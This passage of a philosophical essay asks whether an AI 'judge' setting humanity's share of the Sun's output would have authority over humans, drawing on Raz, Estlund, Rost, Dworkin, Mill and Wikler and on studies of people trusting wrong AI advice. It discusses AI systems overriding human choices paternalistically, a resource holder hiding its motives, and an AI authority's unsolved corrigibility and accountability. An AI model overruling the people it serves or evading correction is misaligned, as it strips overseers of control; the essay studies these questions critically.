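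This difference is a matter of degree. Sunlight that humans left unused would be lost to everyone, and humans could refuse to give up a surplus or could raise a population that depended on it.

If a threshold that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, the setter can allow for this by aiming above its best estimate. Suppose that a low error does nine times as much harm as a high error of the same size, that harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, and that the possible errors follow a bell curve. The best choice is then the level with a 90% chance of being high enough, which is about 1.28 standard deviations above the best estimate. A setter whose uncertainty was 0.36 on a base-10 log scale, the panel's typical error, would add 0.46 and choose nearly three times its best estimate. An AI judge that mistook its own spread of 0.05 for its whole uncertainty would add only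 about 16%. A consistent but overconfident judge would therefore give humanity very little protection against the error that the model cannot measure. The nine-to-one ratio is also a value judgement about the claims of humans and other minds, so somebody has to choose it.

### Whether people would notice

If an AI judge's bias is hard to detect, it matters whether people would treat its answers with caution. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser before giving a final answer. The researchers instructed some advisers to argue for the correct answer every time and others for the wrong one.

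Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted quickly, accepting advice from reliable advisers 67% of the time and from unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. In another experiment, which did give feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. These were factual questions with definite answers. People who asked an AI judge what was enough would get no such feedback, and no experimenter could ever provide it.

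*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' moral judgements whether or not it came with an argument. Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

Visible reasoning may make an AI system seem more authoritative without making it more reliable. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that the step-by-step "thinking" many AI products display resembles human reasoning closely enough for people to infer that the system understands, although the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer. They have no data of their own but cite an earlier study of medical AI in which an explanation contradicted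 known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

People differ in whether they treat AI as a moral authority. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), some participants who had discussed moral dilemmas with a reasoning model thought it had more ethical knowledge than they did. One had thought an act was categorically wrong until the model called the situation ambiguous. Others did not treat the AI as an authority on morality, and one described it as a "soulless machine" that calculates how many people it is best to save. In a study reported in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and saw low to moderate mental agency and little capacity for experience in the AI systems.

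People also distinguish between applying a moral rule and making one. In a study for *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants' average preference for an AI was 46.9 when the task was to ensure that others followed moral rules, and 34.5 when it was to make moral decisions. Participants more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives when the task was compliance (35%, against 18% for decisions), and more often mentioned that each moral situation is unique when the task was making decisions (52%, against 33% for compliance). Many of these people might accept an AI that checked whether humanity was receiving its share, but still want humans to decide how large the share should be.

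## Would a better judge have the right to decide?

Suppose a correct sufficiency threshold exists and the AI judge has found it. The judge announces that humanity has a claim to 10,000 times the sunlight that Earth now receives. People would have good reason to believe the figure, but it would not follow that they had to obey the judge.

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. A doctor has theoretical authority because her diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe it. A legislature claims practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. When it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, it creates a duty to slow down, even for a driver who knows that 60 would be safe. If the AI judge has only theoretical authority, humans who insist on 20,000 times Earth's sunlight are making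 a mistake, but they are not disobeying anyone.

### Knowing best and being boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that people should have power because they know better. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he imagines a person who thinks he should rule because he is right about what the law should be, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He makes the same objection to giving economists extra votes because they understand the economy better than most voters.

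In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people judge them better. In an earlier essay, he explained why democrats are tempted to deny this. If there is a truth about the common good, the people who know it seem to have a claim to power, so anyone who finds rule by an elite absurd may conclude that there is no such truth. Estlund objects instead to the inference that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. His objection therefore applies even if moral realists are right and 10,000 is exactly the correct figure.

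An expert could still have authority if some further principle connected expertise with the right to rule. Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of people could accept it, not counting the crazy and the vicious. Economists fail this test even if they are right, because some reasonable citizens could doubt them. An AI judge would probably fail it too, because it could not show a record of correct judgments about how much is enough.

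Caplan's replies are a problem for anyone who wants humans to decide instead. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues that majorities also boss people around, and that ruling others without knowing better is more arrogant than ruling them because you do. On his view, a panel of economists that blocks a tariff only stops the majority from bossing consumers. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that majorities are bosses but says that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answers, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy.

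The tariff example closely resembles setting a sufficiency threshold. A human vote on humanity's share would also decide how much digital minds had to give up, and humans might not even be the majority. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement as well as rule by experts. If he is right, being correct still does not give a judge the right to be obeyed, but a human assembly does not automatically have that right either.

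Another argument for expert rule is that incompetent people should not hold power. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose article Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, thinks that uninformed and irrational people should have no vote. He can still agree that expertise is not a sufficient reason to hold power. Applied to humanity, his argument might show that humans should not set the threshold, but it would not show who should. It also needs an absolute standard of competence, since ordinary drivers are not unfit to drive just because racing drivers are better.

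*Estlund on Epistocracy* adds a more modest argument against rule by experts, which is that the available options may depend on who chooses. Humans might peacefully keep to a share of 9,000 times Earth's sunlight if they had chosen it themselves, but resist a share of 10,000 times if a machine had announced it. Letting humans choose could then lead to a better result even if 10,000 was the better figure.

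### Serving reasons that people already have

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave the most influential account of how better judgement could create authority, which he called the service conception. He held that one party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working things out herself. For example, citizens already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a well-designed tax law tells them how much to pay. The directives must be based on people's existing reasons, and they then replace those reasons when people decide what to do.

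Raz also sets an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government psychologists could choose better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose.

This theory is hard to apply to a threshold, because a threshold settles both what one party owes another and what is good for the recipient. The AI judge's authority over the resource holder is easier to establish than its authority over humans. If humanity has a claim to enough, the resource holder already has a reason to provide it, and it would probably provide too little if it judged the amount itself. An accurate judge would help it do what it already ought to do. The independence condition is no obstacle, since autonomy doesn't give debtors a reason to calculate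 their own debts.

Humans, too, ought not to take what others have a stronger claim to, and self-interest could bias them as badly as it would bias the resource holder. A ruling that humanity's special claim ended at 10,000 could help them avoid wronging digital minds. But how much is enough also depends on what future humans want. Raz thinks that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", and choosing humanity's future seems a clear case of this. The independence condition would leave that choice to humans even if a machine could choose better.

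The AI judge cannot say how much humans may fairly claim without assuming what kind of life the resources are for. Humans would have to choose that kind of life first to respect the independence condition. The judge could then work out what resources it would require and whether other minds had a stronger claim to them.

On Raz's account, authority also binds only the people who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. If the Huaorani understood their own needs better than the judge did, its ruling on those needs would not bind them, though it might bind their neighbours. But a single share set for the whole species can't bind some humans and leave others free. Because authority varies by person and matter, Raz also doubts that states have all the authority they claim.

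When several shares are equally defensible, nobody has a prior reason to favour one of them. Raz can still explain why a ruling might bind, because he regards securing coordination as a main source of political authority. Humans and the resource holder may both gain from settling on one figure and planning around it. But both sides must be willing to follow whoever sets the threshold, and that may not be the cleverest candidate.

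Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that Raz gives conflicting answers on whether people must be able to tell that an authority is a good one. In a 2006 article, Raz writes that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", because people who pick their authorities haphazardly will not reliably act better. Elsewhere he says that a government resting on sound principles keeps its authority over Nazis and religious extremists who reject those principles. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose. If subjects must have good grounds for trusting an authority, obeying it is still an exercise of their own judgement, but no government has authority over people who sincerely disagree after careful inquiry. If it is enough that the authority is actually good, governments can bind such people, but those people aren't following their own judgement at all when they obey.

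On the stricter reading, an AI that correctly judged how much is enough would have no authority until people had good grounds to trust it. On the looser reading, it could have authority over people who could not tell it from a confident fraud, which is hard to accept for a decision that might be permanent.

Other critics object that an authority can improve people's conduct without having the right to command them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would invest better by following all her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to demand obedience. Raz could reply that people may choose not to pursue money, or that it is better for them to make their own financial decisions. Both replies are weaker for the part of the threshold that concerns other minds' claims.

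The political philosopher Thomas Christiano imagines George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will run it less effectively than anyone else. Following their orders is the best way for him to slow production, so the Nazis appear to meet Raz's test, although it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him. Humans beside a resource holder could be in a similar position. If resistance would be ruinous, they might do best to obey whatever it said, but that would show only that it was powerful. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the objection that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule, and asks whether consent or shared membership of a community could create one. An AI judge would have neither unless humans consented to its authority or came to see it as one of their own.

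Travis Quigley accepts Raz's starting point but draws a weaker conclusion. He argues that people do better if they obey the state automatically, by habit, but break the habit when something is clearly wrong, than if they shut out their own reasons altogether. On his view, the service conception would support a strong habit of following the AI judge's figure, but humans could still reject a clearly wrong ruling, such as one that left too little sunlight for the biosphere to survive.

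### Equality, diversity and guardians

Some arguments for democracy do not depend on doubting experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises one of them, Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If the AI judge reasoned far beyond human understanding, people might be unable to tell whether it treated them as equals, even if it did. They would see only its final figure, not whether it had given each human the same weight as each digital mind or half as much.

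This requirement favours simple thresholds. A rule that gives each person one quadrillionth of all accessible resources may be less accurate than one that adjusts for need, but anyone can check that the shares are equal. The requirement could also work against humans, because if digital minds are equals too, they can demand a visible say of their own. Christiano's principle lets humans object to an opaque judge, but it doesn't give them the right to set their own share alone.

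The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by its results, arguing that a group whose members think in different ways can reason together and outperform individual experts. This argument loses its force if we assume that the AI judge is right, because a right to decide that rests only on better judgment would pass to a more accurate machine. Rost points out that Landemore is comparing people with the same general kind of mind. Nobody knows whether a diverse human group would keep its advantage over a very different kind of mind. Landemore's argument might instead support a panel that included several AI systems.

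Other philosophers think that accuracy cannot fully explain the right to decide. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions does not fully explain their authority, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* concludes that Raz's test does not capture when a democracy is legitimate.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) rejects expert rule without questioning whether experts exist. An expert's directives are useful only if they make up for a weakness in the people who follow them. He argues that in a society with diverse outlooks, citizens normally have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. The same could happen with AI judges. One community might have good grounds to trust a system that had served it well for decades, while another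 might have equally good grounds to trust a rival. Neither system would then have authority over all of humanity unless the two agreed.

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the most sustained modern critique of guardianship, the idea that people with superior knowledge should govern. According to Rost, Dahl argues that guardians would need practically impossible levels of knowledge and virtue, and that no identifiable group has ever shown such competence. A competent AI judge would overcome the objection about knowledge but only partly the one about virtue, since a judge can give one correct verdict and still be dangerous to obey the next time. Dahl's historical point also means that the judge would have to prove its competence to people who could not fully check its work.

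People value governing themselves, so they could object even to a competent guardian. If the guardian decreed exactly the right share for humans, they would still have had no say in it. This objection is strong when the choice is about how humans live, but much weaker when it is about what they take from others, because self-government doesn't include a right to settle other people's claims.

### Rost's six tests

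Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines concerns like these into six tests. He applies them to an imagined AI authority that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited role. Human institutions keep every power they have not delegated, can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of the tests.

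| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, question it and impose penalties? | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
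| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller bodies cannot, and stay within its limits? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

The four structural failures would persist however engineers built the system, but Rost thinks institutional design could deal with two of them. One is that a single AI authority is a single point of failure. Several systems that checked one another would reduce this risk. The other is that subsidiarity fails because a successful authority tends to grow. Legislatures give it more work when it performs well, crises push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between problems are blurred. Rost proposes a written mandate with limits that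 independent reviewers can enforce.

An AI judge whose only task was to set humanity's threshold would still face this pressure. People would soon ask it how to divide the share, whether a larger population changed the figure, and whether some communities were wasting what they had. If it made one ruling and then stopped, its power could not grow in this way, but nobody could ask it to correct a mistake.

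Rost thinks legitimacy needs new theory, and his argument rests on a distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. People could follow opaque reasoning if they saw it, and engineers may learn to reveal it, but incomprehensible reasoning would remain beyond human minds even if every step were visible. On the public-reason view associated with John Rawls, political power needs justifications that reasonable citizens can assess, and they cannot assess a justification that no human can follow.

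Rost also finds that safeguards that normally back one another up could fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. Suppose three independent checks each miss an abuse one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on overseers understanding what the authority is doing, they may miss the same abuses, and the rate could rise to one in ten. Rost classes the accountability problem as technical, but concedes that this shared weakness looks structural.

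### Must rulers and ruled have similar minds?

These findings rest on Rost's claim that theories of governance presuppose cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those who obey have roughly equal minds. Yet governments legitimately rule many people who cannot follow their reasoning. Children are one example, although their inability is usually temporary. Adults also obey courts whose judgments they do not understand, and a defendant may lose a case because of a rule of evidence she could not explain.

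Rost answers that a 200-page judgment may be hard to read, but a sufficiently diligent citizen could follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. That is true of most citizens, but a defendant with a severe intellectual disability could not follow it however hard she tried, and the court still has authority over her. She is protected because a lawyer, an appeal judge or a journalist can follow the ruling and say if it is wrong. Raz similarly argues, in a passage Kirby quotes, that people with limited understanding can usually still recognise that a principle is justified, partly by relying on the testimony of others.

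Rost's premise is therefore too strong as a claim about individuals. A more plausible, weaker version is that the governed need someone they can rely on to check their rulers. An AI judge whose reasoning no human could follow would fail this version too, unless other AI systems could check it. Humans would then need grounds they could assess for trusting those systems.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is correct. An AI judge could similarly give people a way to check some of its findings, such as how much light a forest needs, but not its judgment of how much weight human settlement beyond Earth deserves.

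Rost's argument also depends partly on how he defines "radical" asymmetry. He calls an asymmetry radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to sustain the usual safeguards, so it follows largely from the definition that those safeguards fail. He answers a related complaint, that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, by showing that existing institutions get mixed results on them. This shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not whether a particular AI judge would pass.

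Whether a better judge would have the right to decide may depend on the question as much as on the judge. An AI system could be vastly more intelligent than any human and still base its threshold on a few values that people understood and disputed. Its ruling would then face ordinary disagreement, which political institutions already exist to handle. If its threshold followed from considerations that no human could grasp, Rost's finding about legitimacy would apply fully.

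### Advice, arbitration and rule

An AI judge that only gives advice needs no right to rule. In the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and allowed the program's scores to inform a sentence but not determine it. Even a program that predicted better than judges would not have gained the right to decide who went to prison.

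Rost doubts that the line between advising and deciding would hold if the gap in ability were very large, because human judges must be able to form their own view. An advisory AI judge therefore needs evidence that it is reliable and a human body that is able and willing to disagree with it. Jones and colleagues found that people often accept wrong advice from AI when they get no feedback, so it would be better for that body to work out its own figure before seeing the AI's.

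An arbitrator has more power, because both sides agree in advance to accept its ruling on a stated question. Their consent gives the arbitrator an authority that expertise cannot, but it also limits that authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Locke's view that people cannot consent to a power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" them. On that view, if an arbitrator knowingly left humans unable to survive, its ruling would not bind them, even if they had agreed to accept it.

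Consent must also be genuine. David Hume argued that a person carried onto a ship against his will does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because his only alternative is a stormy sea. Humans who depended on the resource holder for light and food would be in a similar position. A terrible alternative does not always cancel consent, since soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for safety are bound by the promise. But the soldiers agree explicitly, and silence would be very little evidence of consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons counts silence as consent only if everybody understands what it means and people can object easily and without losing much. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer gives the example of a window washer who swings into a boardroom and proposes a meeting. The board does not agree to anything by failing to object. Nor would humans consent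 to an AI judge's figure merely by failing to complain after it was announced.

Raz gives consent a much smaller role, because he thinks people can validly consent only to an authority that is legitimate anyway, or nearly so. He and the consent theorists could accept arbitration by a competent judge that both parties had freely chosen, but they would disagree if the parties freely chose a poor one. Arbitration would also need some way to hold the resource holder to its promise, and a remedy if the judge favoured one side or ruled on a question nobody had put to it.

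A binding role for an AI judge is hardest to justify without consent. The best defence comes from functionalists, who hold that a state may rule people who have not agreed if its rule is necessary for urgent moral ends, such as basic justice. They argue that requiring consent lets a capricious few block arrangements that everybody needs. The same could be true of a threshold for how much is enough, because people may suffer if nobody sets one. But this shows only that someone must have the power to set it. If a human assembly with good advice could do so adequately, the argument does not support rule by an AI judge.

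Simmons asks functionalists to imagine a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it justly. Most people feel that it still lacks the right to rule there. The philosopher Anna Stilz explains this by arguing that political institutions should in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them. An AI judge that set a perfect threshold for an unwilling humanity would not reflect them in this way either. To bind humans without their consent, it would have to be necessary, recognisably fair to them and open to correction, and it would have to overcome the failures that Rost identifies. Nobody has yet shown how it could meet all these conditions.

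The AI judge's figure could bind the resource holder but only advise humans. The holder would have to provide at least that much, because the holder owes the debt and has a motive to understate it. Humans could accept the figure, argue for more or waive part of it. Digital minds would then need protection against excessive human claims. Setting a maximum for humanity would require an arbitrator whom both humans and digital minds had accepted.

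## When would a threshold set by AI be paternalistic?

An AI arbitrator that set a maximum for humanity would be paternalistic if it did so because it thought that more would be bad for humans. Setting the same maximum because digital minds had a stronger claim to the remaining sunlight would not be paternalistic, though some people would complain in both cases that a machine was treating them like children.

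The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

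A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets meets these conditions if legislators pass it only to protect riders who would rather go without. The consent condition can be met even when nobody objects, because someone who doesn't know what others are doing to her hasn't consented to it. An AI judge could therefore act paternalistically towards people who had never heard of its ruling.

### Refusing more

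Suppose humans ask for 20,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives, and the AI judge allows them 10,000 times because digital minds would suffer without the rest. This is not paternalism, because the judge is protecting the digital minds. The ruling might still be unjust, for instance if the judge exaggerated what the digital minds needed. But humans would have to argue that it is unjust, not that how they live is their own business.

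Suppose nobody else needs the light, and the judge refuses because it expects great wealth to make humans idle and quarrelsome. This refusal is paternalistic, and humans can reply that the risk is theirs to take.

A judge could have both reasons, and Dworkin asks whether "only" in his definition is too strong for mixed motives. Changing the facts would help separate the two reasons. If a new source of energy met all their needs and the judge still refused, concern for the digital minds' claims could not explain the refusal. The resource holder might also give either reason to hide that it wants the light.

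Paternalists disagree about when they may interfere with a person's choice. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he did, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. By the soft standard, an AI judge could delay a dangerous increase in humanity's share while it explained the danger, but it could not keep refusing once people understood and still wanted the increase.

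Paternalists also disagree about whether to override people's ends or only correct their choice of means. Suppose humans wanted more energy to make their lives safer, and the AI judge knew that the machines they planned to run with it would probably kill them. A weak paternalist, who would correct only the means, could support refusing the energy. If people knew the danger and wanted the adventure anyway, only a strong paternalist, who would also override their ends, could support refusing it. Weak paternalism suits an AI judge better, since an AI's advantage over humans is easiest to establish on questions of fact. But the AI would still have to know what people's ends were, and eight billion people have many different ones.

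It is also debatable whether declining to give someone more interferes with her liberty. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves her inheritance to another child with instructions to use it in her best interests. His motive is paternalistic, but she had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he has limited her freedom. A resource holder could similarly argue that humans have no special claim to more than the threshold, and that it is only declining to make them a gift.

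That defence fails if the judge set the threshold according to its own view of what is good for humans. Suppose it decides that 5,000 times Earth's sunlight is enough because it thinks people would grow idle with more. When they ask for 10,000, it replies that they have no claim to the extra light. The judge's paternalism is then part of how it defines enough, where people are less likely to notice it. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a broader definition of paternalism that covers this case more easily, because it includes interfering with a person's decision-making and acting with indifference to her values. The threshold would not be paternalistic if humans' claims ended at the point where, by their own standards, more would add little.

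### Insisting on more

Paternalism can also raise humanity's share. Suppose that humans would settle for 1,000 times Earth's sunlight, but the judge thinks they need 10,000 times to live well. The judge would be paternalistic if it refused to let people waive the extra light, or if it built the power stations and cities anyway, so that people who wanted a quieter life had to live among them. Leaving the extra light available would not be paternalistic, since nobody would have to use it.

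The judge might suspect that people were asking for little because they had adapted to having little, but people sometimes choose less for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Wells discusses Mohandas Gandhi's 1932 "fast unto death" against untouchability and against a British plan to give untouchables separate constituencies. In Amartya Sen's terms, Gandhi gave up some well-being to exercise his agency, the pursuit of aims beyond his own good. Force-feeding him for the sake of his health would have overridden that choice. Humans might similarly accept a smaller share so that more digital minds could live well, and a judge that refused their waiver for their own good would prevent an act of generosity.

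Refusing a waiver isn't always paternalistic, because adults who gave up most of humanity's share would also give up what their descendants could have had, and a judge could object for the descendants' sake. Even if only the adults would lose, the judge could use Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, which Dworkin reads as a case for restricting someone's freedom now to preserve it later. The judge might let one generation live on a small share but refuse to make the arrangement permanent.

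### Resources or fixed goods

An AI judge could set a generous amount and still be paternalistic by providing it as goods instead of money. Suppose that each person receives a fixed bundle of goods *b*, such as food, housing and medical care, which costs *m* = *p* · *b* at prices *p*. If a person received *m* in money instead, she could buy *b* or any other bundle *x* for which *p* · *x* ≤ *m*. By her own ranking she could do no worse with the money, and she would do better if she preferred another bundle she could afford.

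The argument assumes that she can buy the goods at those prices and that she follows her own ranking. A provider might have good reasons to supply goods directly if it could produce them more cheaply in bulk or feared that some people would spend the money on weapons. But if it does so because it thinks she would choose badly, it is being paternalistic. A borrower who repaid a loan in groceries because he doubted the lender's judgement would also be paternalistic, and he would still owe the money.

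If humanity received its share as sunlight, people could decide whether to use it for farms, computers or spaceships. If the resource holder instead delivered finished cities with every comfort, it would have made most of those decisions for them. That would be paternalistic even if the comforts took far more energy to provide than people would have asked for in sunlight.

### The argument from childhood

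The strongest argument for letting an AI judge overrule humans is an analogy with how adults treat children. Adults make children go to school and take medicine because adults understand the consequences better. If an AI understands the consequences better than adults do, it seems the AI may overrule adults for the same reason.

Francis Schrag's *Child in the Moral Order* (1977) shows how much our judgment of paternalism depends on the difference between children and adults. Schrag describes a society, the Namuh, in which one class controls every choice of another and sometimes inflicts pain on its members, supposedly out of love. Most readers would condemn it until they learn that the classes are adults and children and that "Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards. Schrag then looks for a trait that separates the two groups at around 21. Most children have basic language by six, and puberty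 has no clear connection to the ability to run one's own life. Reasoning improves too gradually to mark a boundary, and more exact tests of logical skill are a poor guide to who can cope in the world.

He concludes that a gradual scale fits human development better than a sharp boundary, but that it could lead to rule over adults. He recommends keeping the boundary anyway, partly because he expects self-appointed parents of adults to exploit them.

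Godwin (2020) argues in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* that if a child's lack of some ability justifies overruling her, it is hard to see why an adult who lacks the same ability should be exempt. Godwin's example is a town official who can order people to change their diets and bar them from buying sugary food. One resident rejects strong evidence that her diet will give her diabetes. Another accepts the evidence but can't resist sugar, and a third would change her diet as soon as someone explained the risk. Coercion might benefit the first two, but it would only humiliate the third.

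The official knows more than all three, so knowing more cannot justify coercion. The justification depends on whether people would still choose badly with the official's help. An AI judge that could explain the dangers of a very large share would have no paternalistic reason to force anyone who would listen, and it could not assume that all humans were like the resident who rejects the evidence.

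Some people would still choose badly, but many societies already let competent adults do that. For example, patients may refuse treatment that their doctors consider essential. Godwin infers that this right rests on the view that a person's health isn't a sufficient reason to use force against her, rather than on a belief that adults choose best. Someone who wants an AI judge to overrule adults must therefore explain why it may do so when doctors may not. The comparison with children is also incomplete, because parents usually expect their children to take over their own decisions. An AI judge that remained superior might never let adults do so.

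### Competence as a threshold or a ranking

The philosopher Daniel Wikler considered a similar argument in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the usual term of its day for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Ordinary adults sometimes restrict these people's freedom because those people understand less. Highly gifted people understand more than ordinary adults, so they might seem justified in restricting ordinary adults in turn. Wikler answers that competence can be a threshold instead of a ranking, so that someone who can manage the normal tasks of life is competent to run her own affairs, however much cleverer other people are.

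Suppose a person with a mild disability has an ability of 70, an ordinary adult 100, a gifted adult 130 and an AI judge 1,000. If a gap of 30 gives one person the right to overrule another, the ordinary adult may overrule the disabled person, the gifted adult the ordinary one, and the AI judge all three. If competence instead means having at least the 85 needed for life's normal tasks, only the person at 70 falls short. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a view like the second, arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones for their own good but does not let people with enhanced minds restrict those with normal ones.

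However, the difficulty of life's normal tasks depends on how society is arranged. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities often don't seem dull on certain farms but do once they move to the city. The majority "arranges society to suit themselves", and the others become incompetent although their abilities haven't changed. So those who pass the threshold also help to set it. If AI systems arranged contracts, markets and machines to suit themselves, life's tasks might require 500, and every human would fall short.

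In that later chapter, Wikler asks whether people engineered to be more intelligent would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions. He answers, "In a word: yes." The introduction to the same book, *Human Enhancement Ethics*, describes this answer as tentative and limited to certain circumstances. Hanson uses the scenario as a test for paternalists, who he says should ask whether they would accept being ruled by future people with much better minds.

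Competence as a threshold therefore protects humans only in a world they can manage. An AI that built a society too complicated for humans, and then took charge of them for their own safety, would have caused the incompetence it was responding to. It could instead keep some places simple enough for people to run, or give them assistants that make difficult tasks easier, and humanity's sufficient share might have to include the resources for this. Wikler denies that everyone has a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. Humans would need to argue that their claim to a manageable world outweighed what other minds would lose by it, which is again a dispute about justice.

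Many doctors and ethicists require more competence for riskier decisions. A patient may need little understanding to accept a safe treatment but much more to refuse one that would save her life. Fixing humanity's share of the Sun's output, perhaps permanently, would be one of the riskiest decisions people had ever made. A judge who took this approach could find ordinary adults competent to run their own lives but not to choose that share.

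### Mill's exception for whole societies

Mill, one of the best-known opponents of paternalism, held that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. But as *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* explains, he meant this to protect only "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children and what he called "backward" societies, where he accepted benevolent despotism until people were capable of listening to reason.

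Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, from 1823 to 1858, and he defended British rule as a way of improving the people under it. His exception to the principle of liberty treated whole peoples as children, although Indian adults had been running farms, courts and cities for centuries. It also let the rulers decide when their subjects had matured, and rulers who drew revenue from a country had a reason to keep finding it unready.

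An AI judge could decide that humanity isn't ready for liberty, as Mill did about some peoples. By Mill's test it would be wrong, because humans can listen to reasons and change their minds. The judge might reply that nobody can be persuaded by reasoning too advanced to follow. But a colonial governor could have said much the same about his subjects if he argued only in a language they had never learned.

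### Overriding a choice to protect later choices

A more limited defence of paternalism is that it can preserve people's ability to choose. Martha Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave each person free to use them or not. *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum’s Political Philosophy* (Katzer, 2010) explains that this is how she tries to keep an objective account of the human good from limiting people's liberty. On her view, a government should make sure that everyone can eat well, but someone with plenty of food may fast.

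Rutger Claassen's *Capability Paternalism* (2014) argues that a capability theory becomes paternalistic to the extent that it promotes the activity itself and not just the opportunity, and that it cannot always avoid doing so. Compulsory schooling is easy to defend, because adults who never learned to read have lost many later opportunities. Protecting adults' health is harder to defend, because although an adult who ruins her health by choice also loses many later opportunities, stopping her means overriding a competent person.

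Claassen warns that such exceptions can multiply until they are no longer exceptional. A higher threshold could justify much more interference. If the threshold for health is survival, protecting it might justify banning a few deadly drugs, but if it is the best health that medicine can provide, protecting it could justify controlling what people eat at every meal. A judge that had to keep everybody living Bostrom and Shulman's fantastically good life, whether or not they wanted it, could interfere almost without limit. If society must always restore the capabilities people throw away, instead of holding them responsible, it also has a reason to stop them from doing so.

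Overriding a choice is easiest to defend when the choice would permanently destroy a basic capability and explaining this to the people making it has failed to change their minds. An AI judge might therefore block a vote to give up the sunlight that keeps the biosphere alive, but not a vote for a plain life that later generations could change.

Katzer doubts that an account of what is good for people can support liberty by itself. He argues that Nussbaum's liberal principles follow only if she also assumes a strong view of human equality. If he is right, an AI judge could know exactly what makes a human life go well and still see nothing wrong with running someone's life for them. It would object only if it also regarded humans as equals entitled to make their own choices.

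### Overruled by other humans

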